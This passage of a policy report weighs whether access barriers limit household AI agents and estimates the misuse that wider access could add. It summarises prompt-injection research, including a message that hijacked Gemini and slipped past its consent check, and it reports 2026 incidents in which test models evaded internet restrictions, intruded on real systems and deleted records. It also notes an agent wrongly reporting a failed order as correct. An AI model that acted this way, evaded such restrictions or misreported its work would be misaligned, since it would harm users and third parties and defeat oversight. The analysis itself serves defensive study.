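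Blocking lowers a weak agent's score less than a strong agent's. *Back to Basics* (2026) identified nine sites that blocked the researchers' network, which accounted for 20 of the 300 tasks in a popular test on live websites. One version of the researchers' agent scored 25.7% on the full set and 26.1% without those sites, a small difference because it failed most of the other tasks too. An agent that completed 90% of the other tasks but none of those 20 would score 84% on the full set.

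*AgentHeal* (2026) lists access barriers such as login walls, expired sessions, regional blocks and usage quotas. Better reasoning does not give an agent a password or a higher quota, so these barriers should account for a growing share of failures as models improve.

Published success rates are a poor guide to how much these barriers matter for personal accounts. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that none of the 300 tasks in that live test requires a login. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that some researchers count blocked tasks as failures while others don't report them, so two agents with the same score may have met different barriers.

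### APIs compared with the screen

If agents worked much better through APIs, a company could hold them back just by not offering one. Several experiments have compared how well agents do the same tasks through different channels.

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, set up four simulated online shops and 91 tasks, from finding a product to paying for it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, used 440 desktop tasks. Some of their agents could only click and type on the screen, while others could only use a set of commands for each program. *MCPWorld* (2025) also tested agents that could do both.

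| Experiment | Screen only | API or commands only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner and colleagues, online shopping | 57% | 62% or 64%, depending on the API | Not tested |
| *MCPWorld*, everyday computer tasks | 70.65% | 53.23% | 75.12% |
| Zhou and colleagues, desktop software | 59.1% | 48.2% | Not tested |

The results conflict mainly because the interfaces differed in what they covered. The shops' APIs offered everything the tasks needed, including checkout. In the desktop experiment, the original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual requirements. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing functions, success rose to 69.3%, well above the rate for agents using the screen. They used the test's marking scheme to find the gaps, so 69.3% is an upper limit on what better commands would achieve.

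An agent that has to rely on an API alone can do worse than one that only browses if the API covers too little. Giving the agent both API and browser access avoids this problem. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents with APIs beat agents that only browsed, and agents with both did best.

The gap in success between agents that use a screen and agents that use an API may now be small. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran the same models through a screen and through a text API, and the scores differed by no more than four points on each of the four kinds of task. The tasks involved navigating simulated buildings and picking out objects in videos, so the result may not carry over to shopping accounts.

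APIs are still faster and cheaper than web pages. In the simulated shops, a task took 291 seconds and cost $0.52 through web pages. Through either API it took about a minute, and it cost $0.10 or $0.27 depending on the API. The woman would hardly notice the difference on a single purchase, but it would matter to a developer whose agent checks prices for a million people.

### Five services at once

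The errand depends on five services, so even modest barriers at each one can often block it. If each service is open to the agent with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all five are open 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the probability is 0.95, all five are open 77% of the time.

The lower value is realistic for online shops. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' sites with software that openly identified itself as automated. The software could not read the home page of 105 sites (18.9%).

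Real barriers are not independent, because they are more common on some kinds of site than on others. In the same census, 8% of sports and venue sites were unreadable, compared with 29% of retail sites and 43% of travel sites, although the census included only 35 travel sites. By the same arithmetic, an agent that needs five sports sites would find them all open 66% of the time, and one that needs five travel sites only 6% of the time, so the overall average would be misleading for both.

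A single decision can also close many sites at once. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that one large network operator now blocks agents by default on pages of new domains that carry advertising. If one such decision settled access to all five of the woman's services, they would all be open together 80% of the time and closed together the other 20%. A block on her mailbox would probably block her other accounts too, because they send their confirmation links there.

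Agents are also more likely to make errors of their own when a task spans several services. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) cites results for a leading 2025 agent, which completed 61.7% of tasks on a set of test websites but only 35.4% of those that involved more than one site.

However, an agent can often reach a service in more than one way. Suppose the official interface works 80% of the time, and the agent can use the website instead in three-quarters of the remaining cases. The agent can then reach the service 95% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75). With a fallback like that at every service, the chance of reaching all five rises from 33% to 77%, even though no company has opened anything new.

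### The argument that agents open closed systems

Marro and Torr (2026) take this substitution much further in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, arguing that agents will make closed systems interoperable whether or not their owners agree.

They start with the reasons platforms are closed: connecting two systems takes expensive engineering, owners gain from keeping users in, and terms of service often forbid automation. AI models remove most of the engineering cost because they can read the documentation for an unfamiliar API and write code that converts one company's data format into another's. If the owner offers no API, an agent can use the website that the owner has to keep open for people. They claim that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can. If so, refusing to offer an API no longer protects the platform from competition.

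On WebArena, a set of test websites, the best agent score rose from about 9% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. This is good evidence that agents can operate websites, but WebArena runs on the researchers' own servers, where no company is trying to keep agents out. ClawBench is a harder test because it uses live platforms, and anti-bot checks stopped agents on several of them.

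Marro and Torr acknowledge security risks. Prompt injection can make an agent reveal a password, and people who only supervise a system become worse at stepping in when it fails. Improvised connections are also fragile. After a small change to a web page, an agent might miss a field without anyone noticing. If the missing field were the standing charge in an energy tariff, the agent could recommend the more expensive contract. Each connection also needs maintenance when the website or the AI model changes, which adds to a cost that first looked close to zero.

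Platforms also lose money when agents skip advertisements or get around paid APIs. Marro and Torr reply that agents should respect the same billing, rate limits and contracts as human developers. They thereby give up much of their argument, because Amazon's conditions require an agent to stay away if Amazon has asked it to. Amazon could therefore still keep agents out of its store.

Closing an API probably protects a platform less than it used to. Whether agents can operate without the platform's consent depends on the courts and technical defences as well as the agents' capabilities.

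### Whether a closed API stops an agent

When people can do a task on a website, an agent without API access mostly uses the website instead. Budgeting apps logged in with customers' passwords before banks offered APIs, and Perplexity's Comet shopped in customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* reports a small experiment in which three of four large merchants refused software that declared itself automated when it tried to open their offer pages. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, looked like an ordinary visitor and could read all of those three sites. The assistant did not log in or buy anything, so the experiment shows only that it could access the sites.

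When an API is closed, an agent can't get data that never appear on screen, such as an insurer's internal risk category or a thermostat's full record of readings. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found that human-verification checks also stop some agents, because the agents' own safety rules forbid getting around such checks. These checks mostly hold back the more careful agents.

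An agent becomes harder to limit when it switches from an API to a site's web pages. Marro and Torr point out that web pages, unlike APIs, have no standard way to specify which buttons an agent may press, or how often. A site owner who would accept agents that only compare prices may therefore ban all agents.

Agents that work through the screen can still be limited. ClawBench's interception software blocked the final request in all 153 trial runs by people, without blocking ordinary navigation. An agent's provider could use the same method to hold every order until the customer approves it. But the researchers had to identify the right request on each site by hand, and a provider would have to keep a list of these requests current for thousands of shops.

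Records are also weaker when an agent works through a browser instead of an API. An API can log which agent cancelled which subscription. If the agent works in a customer's browser, the shop's log may show only that the customer's account cancelled it, and the best account of what the agent saw is the agent's own. In the merchant experiment, none of the four sites provided a signed offer before purchase that could later prove which price or refund terms the agent had accepted.

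The agent's account of what it did may also be wrong. In one ClawBench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was ordering a meal on DoorDash and noted that both items in the cart were correct. But its checkout request lacked a required field, so it had not placed a valid order. A provider can keep screenshots and network records to catch such errors, but the shop and the customer then depend on the provider to save and share them.

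A company that wants to keep agents off its website has to offer an API that covers what the agents' users want done. Amazon's portability API is not enough because it does not cover purchases.

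## Estimating the misuse that wider access would bring

When a company closes its API, many agents use its website instead, so some misuse happens whether or not anyone opens a new channel. An estimate of the harm from opening one should therefore include only the misuse that the new channel would add.

### Counting added harm

The estimate starts by identifying who would gain new access, and to which data and actions. A thief who already has a customer's Amazon password gains nothing from a new Amazon API, but a company that sees only what she types into its chatbot might gain a year of her orders. With read access, a dishonest company could sell her data or a fraudster could use it to write a convincing scam message, and either could also spend her money if they had write access.

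The next inputs are the number of attacks, the share that succeed and the average loss to victims. That loss should include the hours people spend recovering an account and any harm to others whose data are in it.

The last step is to subtract the harm that the opening prevents. Suppose the woman now gives an agent her password, and a shop then lets her grant it permission to spend up to €50 a month instead. A hijacked agent could do less damage, and she could cut it off without changing her password. As a formula:

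added harm = (new attacks × success rate × average loss) + expected losses from dishonest or careless companies − harm avoided when limited permissions replace shared passwords

"New attacks" are attacks on agents that have access only because of the opening. Most of the numbers needed for the formula do not exist. Even the official European statistics on payment fraud do not separate open-banking payments from other transfers. The formula is still useful because rough values can show which unknown matters most.

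### Companies that misuse permitted access

The best-known case of data taken through a permitted API is Cambridge Analytica. In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected data through a Facebook personality quiz app that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook's API then let apps read data about their users' friends as well, and Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, roughly 300 for each person who installed it. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, which built voter profiles.

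Kogan obtained the data without breaking into Facebook. Its rules forbade him to pass the data on, but Facebook learned that he had done so only from a newspaper report in late 2015. It then relied on assurances that the companies holding the data had deleted it. By that time, Facebook had stopped apps from reading most data about users' friends. That restriction was more effective than the rules because it worked even if Facebook never noticed that someone had broken them.

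The case is more useful for estimating how many people wider access can expose than how much each would be harmed, because nobody has established whether the profiles changed any votes. The woman's order history is mostly about her, while her mailbox holds many messages from people who never agreed to share anything with her agent's provider.

A more recent dispute concerns TEFCA and Carequality, two US frameworks through which healthcare providers can request a patient's records for treatment. In January 2026, the medical software company Epic and several healthcare providers sued Health Gorilla, which connects its clients to these frameworks, and some of those clients. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs allege that companies posed as providers, obtained nearly 300,000 records and used them for profit, for instance by marketing them to lawyers looking for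 clients. The complaint describes shell companies, fictitious websites and useless medical documents sent to the network to make the companies look like real clinics.

Health Gorilla denies the allegations and says it suspended the connections when it learned of them. The strongest evidence comes from one of its clients, GuardDog Telehealth, which admitted in March that its business had focused on obtaining records and giving them to law firms. But days later, GuardDog's co-owner said its services had been for treatment.

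It is also unclear who took some of the records. GuardDog said that another company, Unit 387, had used its credentials to request records, and that it did not discover the full extent until 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. Epic dropped its claims against another defendant, SelfRx, in June. Epic had accused SelfRx of retrieving more than 100,000 records, but SelfRx said it did not know who had taken them (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*).

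If the allegations are true, checking companies when they joined was not enough. Health Gorilla was responsible for vetting companies that were also its clients, a potential conflict of interest. Their behaviour after joining was more revealing. One defendant, RavillaMed, allegedly took more than 17,000 records in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, but sent back far fewer than a real clinic would.

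Hospitals could not leave the network freely. The health system UPMC told patients that it was required to participate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records*. A government that requires sharing takes on more of the policing, and the US health IT regulator awarded a new oversight contract in June (Olsen, 2026, *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*).

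Epic has its own interests. The data company Particle Health is suing it for allegedly blocking rivals' access to patient data, and a judge has let the case proceed, according to MedCity News (2026).

Neither Facebook's API nor the health frameworks involved AI agents. Under the health frameworks, a company that falsely claimed to be treating patients could request thousands of records without any of those patients logging in. In Europe, Amazon's portability API and open banking instead require each customer to log in and approve the connection, which would also have stopped most of the impersonators who obtained other people's files under the GDPR. The health case shows how a dishonest company can abuse a sharing network, but it doesn't provide a rate of abuse that would apply to household agents.

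### Hijacked agents in the browser

Prompt injection lets an outsider misuse access that an honest provider holds. Researchers have measured it extensively since 2025, finding success rates from almost zero to more than half.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

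In a test of Opus 4.5 with very strong prompt injections, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figure for 100 attempts would be above 99% (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). It is lower presumably because, in some situations, every variation an attacker tries fails. An estimate that multiplies the single-attempt rate by the number of attempts will therefore overstate how many people a persistent attacker can reach.

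Defences improved considerably during 2026. In February, attacks on the newest Claude model operating a computer through its screen succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards, VentureBeat reported. In July, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5, in which attacks succeeded in one of 14 such scenarios after 200 attempts at each. The table shows the share of individual attempts that succeeded in the July tests.

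| Setting | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browser | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Whole computer | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Whole computer | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Whole computer | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% |

In the computer tests, the safeguard was a set of probes that inspect incoming content for hidden instructions. In the browser tests, Anthropic combined these probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both. The added classifier may explain why the safeguards helped Opus 4.8 so much more in the browser, although the two settings also used different attacks.

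Anthropic tested its own products, and the browser test had 129 scenarios. If attackers could break 2% of such scenarios, a test of that size would still find none about 7% of the time. However, the attackers in the test had advantages that a criminal would usually lack, such as repeated attempts against a known set-up.

In a separate test, Anthropic ran attacks from Gray Swan, a security firm, against its own and other companies' models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Because these rates differ so widely, a single figure for "AI agents" is of little use to someone deciding which agents to let in.

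*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that adding warnings to the instructions of a small open model did little to protect it from malicious text on web pages. *SPIDES* (2026) instead uses fixed rules that label information, hide some of it from the agent and restrict what the agent can do, so the defence does not depend on the model recognising an attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so an estimate of misuse should assume that some attacks will keep getting through.

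### Hijacked agents on phones

Phone agents have done much worse in published tests. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 142 ordinary Android tasks, with malicious instructions planted in emails, posts, calendar entries and other content they would encounter. In runs where the agent reached this content, it carried out at least part of the attack 40.4% to 66.9% of the time. All four general-purpose models were more likely to do this than to finish the user's task safely.

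MAI-UI-8B, a small model that specialises in operating phones, had the lowest rate, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest. MAI-UI-8B never reached the malicious content in 53 of the 142 tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro failed to reach it in 12. Across all 142 tasks, attacks succeeded 25% of the time against MAI-UI-8B and 61% against Gemini 3 Pro. A better agent gets further into its tasks and meets more attacks, so harm can rise as agents improve unless they also get better at resisting attacks.

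These results do not show that phones are inherently that much more dangerous than browsers. Chen and colleagues gave the agents no extra safety instructions in the main test, and their only Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, was older than those in Anthropic's July tests.

Apps also differ in how much they expose an agent to content from strangers. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested attacks hidden in content that other users post. The attacks succeeded at least 30% of the time in apps such as Amazon, Facebook and Temu, and less often in messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Letting an agent read freely in the shopping app for the woman's errand is therefore riskier than it might seem.

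Two other studies found weaknesses in how agents operate phones. Some agents read the screen through Android's accessibility service, which exists mainly to help people with disabilities. *Not an A11y* (2026) examines attacks that put instructions in this channel, including some that the user cannot see. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested whether another app on the phone could misuse an agent, and at least 10 of 15 attacks succeeded against each of the six agents. The attacking app could then get around Android's limits on what it could do. An official interface for screen automation could be built to resist such attacks, but Google has not released the one it must provide to rivals.

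### Attacks on a closed assistant

Gemini already has the deep access to Android that rival assistants are due to receive, and it has been hijacked. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by the security company SafeBreach, describes how researchers took control of Gemini by sending the phone's owner a message through apps such as WhatsApp, Slack or SMS. When the owner asked Gemini to read out notifications, it treated text in the message as instructions.

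The researchers could make Gemini operate smart-home devices, start a video call, invent messages from the owner's contacts and save false memories. They also got past a check that required the owner's agreement by making a "yes" to a harmless question count as approval for something else. They reported the problem to Google in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that it had blocked the attacks. There is no evidence that criminals used the technique, according to The Hacker News (2026).

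Google's control over which assistants got deep access did not prevent any of this, because the attack arrived in an ordinary message. This is the main argument against attributing all agent misuse to openness. If the woman replaces Gemini with a rival that has the same access, the change in harm depends only on how well the rival resists attacks compared with Gemini, and harm could fall. In the competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe, a Gemini model had the highest attack rate and a Claude model the lowest, though the competition did not test phone assistants.

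The argument has limits. Google could fix Gemini for everyone in about three months, but if ten rival assistants had a similar problem, ten developers would each have to notice and fix it. Wider choice will also attract people who do not let any assistant operate their phones today, and for them the whole risk is new.

### What people agree to when they tap "allow"

Amazon's API, open banking and the Android features all rely on consent, which protects people only if they pay attention when asked and understand what they are allowing. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied this in *Android Permissions* (2012), when Android still showed users a list of permissions before they installed an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android now asks for sensitive permissions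 when an app needs them, which gives people more context.

An agent's permissions are harder to understand because each can cover so much. Bologa (2026), in *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition*, points out that notifications can contain private messages, bank transactions and medical reminders. Someone who lets a device display notifications may not think of all these. Apple's terms ban companies that receive forwarded notifications from using them for advertising, profiling or model training. Such limits protect people who tap "allow" without considering what a company might do with the data.

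The user's instructions can be vague too. Bologa cites a researcher who reported in *Nature* that they told ChatGPT only to "continue" and it then sent emails they had not clearly approved. There was no clear record of what the researcher had agreed to.

People pay less attention to prompts they see repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones. Participants heeded the permission warnings less and less, although the decline was slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. An agent could show its user far more prompts than installing apps does. If it asks before every tap, the user may have stopped reading the prompts by the time it reaches a payment, so fewer prompts could protect the user better.

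Google's August security post, by Kleidermacher and Liderman, also discusses consent fatigue. It quotes Ashwini Rao, a security company founder who signed the post, as calling the problem "exponentially worse" with agents because their tasks have many steps. The research on warnings supports the concern, but the post gives no measurement of how much worse the problem is.

People are also unlikely to catch every mistake afterwards. The successful attacks in the public competition left no trace in the agent's final message, so a user who checked only that message would have had no reason to look further.

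### Google's fraud figures

The fraud statistics in the same post cover scams in general, but some could still inform part of an estimate.

| Figure in the post | What it covers | Use in estimating added harm |
|---|---|---|
| $442 billion lost to scams in a year | All scams worldwide | None, without the share that involves agents |
| 68% receive scam calls weekly, and 61% scam texts | Attempts to deceive people | Texts suggest how often an agent might read hostile messages |
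| 44% encounter a mobile scam daily | Scams that reach people on phones | Shows exposure, but not to prompt injection |
| Over 80% of phishing emails are AI-generated | Criminals' own use of AI | None, since they need no access to the victim's phone |
| Over 22,000 AI-related complaints to the FBI, costing nearly $893 million | Reported crimes that involved AI | Gives an average loss of about $40,000 per complaint |

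The scam texts are the most relevant because an agent that reads notifications will read them too. They are written to fool people, but a criminal could send instructions for an agent in the same way.

The FBI's average loss is probably higher than the average loss from agent misuse would be, because people are more likely to report large losses. It also includes crimes in which the criminal persuaded the victim to send money, which doesn't require an agent.

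Google could give the Commission much more useful evidence than the total value of scams worldwide. It already runs Gemini with most of the features that rivals will receive, so it could publish how many attacks it detects per million tasks, how many succeed and what they cost.

### An estimate for screen automation on Android

Screen automation is a suitable opening to test the formula on. From August 2027, it will let a rival assistant operate other apps on the woman's phone. It gives assistants broad write access, and it could also replace some shared passwords, because the assistant works in apps where she is already logged in.

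Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a million people use the wider access in its first year. Without it, 300,000 of them would have given an agent their passwords, and 700,000 would not have let an agent operate their accounts. Each year, the agents of one in ten of the 700,000 encounter an attack, and a successful attack costs €200. There is also a one-in-ten chance that a dishonest or careless provider causes €1 million of damage. The other 300,000 save an average of €1 each by no longer sharing passwords, but their risk of prompt injection stays the same.

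The two success rates in the table are close to real test results. The 0.5% rate is the lowest in the public competition, and the 40% rate is roughly the lowest in the phone tests.

| | Attacks succeed 0.5% of the time | Attacks succeed 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Successful attacks | 350 | 28,000 |
| Losses from hijacked agents | €70,000 | €5,600,000 |
| Expected losses from bad providers | €100,000 | €100,000 |
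| Harm avoided by sharing fewer passwords | −€300,000 | −€300,000 |
| Added harm | −€130,000 | €5,400,000 |

Wider access slightly reduces harm with the robust assistants but adds more than €5 million in harm with the weak ones. The break-even attack success rate is about 1.4%, well within the range of published results. Rates outside the laboratory could be lower, because researchers choose attacks that work and often make sure the agent encounters them. They could also be higher if criminals keep trying.

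The average loss matters as much as the success rate. At the FBI's average of $40,000 per complaint, even 350 successful attacks would cost about $14 million. If the bank still asks for the woman's fingerprint before a payment, and she reads what she is approving, the loss stays closer to €200.

The estimate is also sensitive to a small number of insecure assistants. If 5% of the new users chose an assistant against which 40% of attacks succeed, and the rest chose a robust one, the average success rate would be about 2.5%, and the opening would add almost €150,000 of harm instead of reducing it. That 5% would suffer about four-fifths of the successful attacks. Google may require certification for screen automation, but users can opt out, so the result could depend more on who opts out, and for which assistants, than on how secure the leading assistants are.

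## Testing whether friction protects against loss of control

The estimate for screen automation covers hijacked agents and bad providers, but not an agent that goes wrong without anyone attacking it. Loss of control is harder to estimate because nobody has figures for how often it happens to household agents or how much damage it does. We can still examine the main argument for leaving barriers in place, which is that friction would hold such an agent back.

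Friction can protect people from loss of control even if nobody designed it to. Little of the friction in the household errand exists for that purpose. The GDPR's one-month deadline gives companies time to answer, and Amazon's portability API cannot place orders because the law behind it covers only data.

### Protection by accident and by design

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argues that the effort needed to find personal information has protected much of people's privacy where no law did. Court files, for example, can contain social security numbers and financial details. Anyone could once read them by visiting the records office and searching through thousands of pages, but doing this for large numbers of people took too much work. When searchable files went online, that protection disappeared, although no legislature had voted to remove it.

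Surden calls this a "latent structural constraint", an effort or expense that current technology imposes and that happens to prevent unwanted conduct. While it lasts, it can work better than a law, because it prevents the conduct instead of punishing it later. But a new technology can remove it suddenly. It also hinders legitimate uses, since a historian had as much trouble searching as a stalker did.

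AI agents are removing several such obstacles at once. Few thieves would write 150 letters in someone else's name, and few customers would compare every energy tariff each month, but agents can easily do both. Surden suggests that policymakers ask whether an interest deserves explicit protection once the obstacle that protected it is gone. People's interest in not being impersonated does, so it needs a new safeguard. The tedium of switching energy suppliers does not need replacing, because it mainly protects the suppliers' profits.

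Ohm and Frankle's *Desirable Inefficiency* examines friction that engineers add on purpose. The stock exchange IEX sends every trade through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. An ordinary investor would not notice, but the delay hurts traders who profit from being slightly faster than others. Similarly, an iPhone locks for longer after each wrong passcode. If a phone allowed only one guess an hour, an owner who made three mistakes would lose three hours, while a thief would need about seven months on average to guess a four-digit code.

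Both delays hinder wrongdoers far more than legitimate users. The GDPR's waiting period does not, because a month's wait can ruin a task that must be finished within the month, while a thief collecting files has no deadline.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the broader argument that the real world limits how quickly AI can have large effects. It separates the invention of a method from the products that companies build with it, and both from diffusion, when people adopt the products and adapt to them. Narayanan sees a "big gap between models and products" and warns that a model's test results do not show whether a product is useful. If each stage takes time, people can find faults and write rules before AI handles many important tasks.

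*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct and that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. That objection is right, and the court files show how abruptly a protection that relies on friction can fail.

The gap between models and products also seems to be narrowing. Colville (2026) reports in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that all the major AI companies have released personal agents for ordinary consumers since the middle of the year. These agents may still be slow to come into wide use.

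### How friction could contain a fault

Suppose the woman's agent misreads an instruction and orders a water filter every minute. She looks at her phone every 12 hours, so on average the agent places 360 orders before she notices. If the shop accepts only five automated orders a day, the agent can buy only five filters, or ten if the fault continues past midnight.

A delay works differently because it helps only if someone checks before it ends. If the shop holds each order for an hour, the woman has about an 8% chance of looking at her phone while a given order is still on hold. If it holds orders for 12 hours, she can cancel all of them. A notification that makes her look sooner could therefore help more than a longer hold.

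Holds are most useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or showing the woman's bank statement to a stranger. They are less useful for buying a filter, which she can return. Delaying a transfer to a new payee by a few hours is a minor inconvenience compared with harm she can't reverse.

Friction can also keep a fault in one place. Separate logins stop a problem at the shop from reaching the bank, unless the same agent holds both logins. Limits on each account can also miss a fault that affects many accounts at once. If a faulty update made a million customers' agents each order one unwanted bottle of detergent, every customer would be well below a limit of five orders a day, but the shop would have a million bottles to take back.

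### Four agents and six barriers

A barrier is most useful if it holds back dangerous agents more than useful ones. The grid compares four agents. The faithful agent does what the woman asked, apart from ordinary mistakes. The hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider planted. The fraudster's agent works reliably for a criminal. The fourth agent pursues aims that nobody gave it.

"Stops" means the agent cannot complete the action through that route, and "slows" means it needs more time or effort or has to find another way. The entries are judgments about how each barrier works, since no experiment seems to have compared them all.

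| | Waiting periods | Licences | Contract terms | Technical blocks | Human authentication | Missing write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful agent | Slows | Slows | Stops | Stops | Slows | Stops |
| Hijacked agent | Slows | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops | Stops |
| Fraudster's agent | Slows | Slows | No effect | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Agent with its own aims | Slows | No effect | No effect | Slows | Stops | Slows |

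**Waiting periods** delay the first result for all four agents but don't reduce the number of results. A fraudster whose agent sends 100 file requests a day waits a month, then can receive up to 100 answers a day. An agent with its own aims could do the same, since a delay is almost no obstacle to software. If an outsider has hijacked the woman's agent, the wait gives her a chance to find the request in her sent mail. Waiting periods hinder the faithful agent most because it is the only one with a deadline.

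**Licences** apply to companies. A faithful agent has to wait until its developer obtains a licence or finds a licensed partner. A fraudster has to set up a convincing company or avoid the licensed channel. The lawsuit over American health records alleges that some companies did the former. A hijacked agent keeps its provider's access, as does an agent that develops its own aims. The licence still helps after something goes wrong, because the supervisor knows which company to order to stop. Requiring licensees to test for prompt injection, as Android certification may, would also make hijacking harder.

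Contract terms rely on the threat of a penalty. Surden calculates the expected cost of breaking a rule by multiplying the chance of detection, the chance of enforcement and the penalty. With a 10% chance of detection, a 50% chance of enforcement and a penalty of €1 million, the expected cost is €50,000. A provider that would gain €30,000 from ignoring a shop's terms should therefore keep its agent out, and a faithful agent would stay out. Some providers will take the risk, as Meta did when it declined to exclude Amazon's store from Muse.

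The expected cost is close to zero for a fraudster who expects never to be identified. A hijacked agent and an agent with its own aims have no money to lose. Their providers do, but a provider cannot make an agent comply if it does not know what the agent is doing.

Technical blocks, such as tests that distinguish people from software, stop many faithful agents, partly because some agents' own safety rules forbid getting around them. A fraudster can choose software without such rules. A block has no effect on an agent that someone hijacks after the site has let it in. Whether a block stops an agent with its own aims depends on how capable the agent is and how much effort it can spend.

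**Human authentication** delays the faithful agent by about a minute. As with bank payments, it stops a hijacked agent only if the woman reads what she approves and the agent cannot enter the code itself. The entry for the fraudster is only "slows" because a fraudster may still talk her into approving. An agent with its own aims could also try to mislead her, but its entry assumes that the attempt fails.

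**Missing write access** means a faithful agent can give advice but cannot act on it. A hijacked agent cannot spend money, but it can leak what it reads if it has any way to send data out, and a fraudster can exploit that data. An agent with its own aims might use the website instead, so removing a function from an API offers little protection if the agent also has the customer's password.

Contract terms perform worst in the grid because they hold back only the faithful agent. Authentication performs best because it barely delays the faithful agent and can stop two of the others. A general policy of keeping friction would preserve both, so it is worse than choosing between barriers.

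### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three sets of incidents provided some evidence about these barriers. In each, AI models went beyond a cybersecurity test and acted against real organisations.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. The company did not know which AI model was responsible.

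Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They had been trying to find the answers to a test OpenAI was running.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

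In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems during the company's own testing. In one, a model mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Restricted, but the models got around the restriction | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
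| What the set-up implied | No direct internet access | Internet available, with no explicit ban on using it against others | A simulation without internet access |
| Safeguards | Reduced refusals, no production filters | Developers' cyber filters off | Cyber safeguards off |
| Extent | More than 17,000 recorded events | 10 runs | Seven runs in four incidents |

None of these agents relied on a portability right, a data access request or a feature that a gatekeeper had to open. Keeping Android closed to rival assistants would not have prevented any of the incidents. Wider access still carries risk, because an agent that goes wrong can do more damage if it is already connected to someone's mailbox and bank.

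#### What the tests leave open about consumer agents

The incidents cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for household agents. The models were told to solve hacking exercises, with safeguards switched off, and some of Anthropic's runs lasted up to 34 hours. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs (21%), but some of the tasks wrongly led it to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Bologa also concludes that the AISI tests do not show how ordinary phone assistants behave.

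Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It tested its product safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters that Claude Code uses for autonomous work would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that sells the products and apply to incidents it already knew about.

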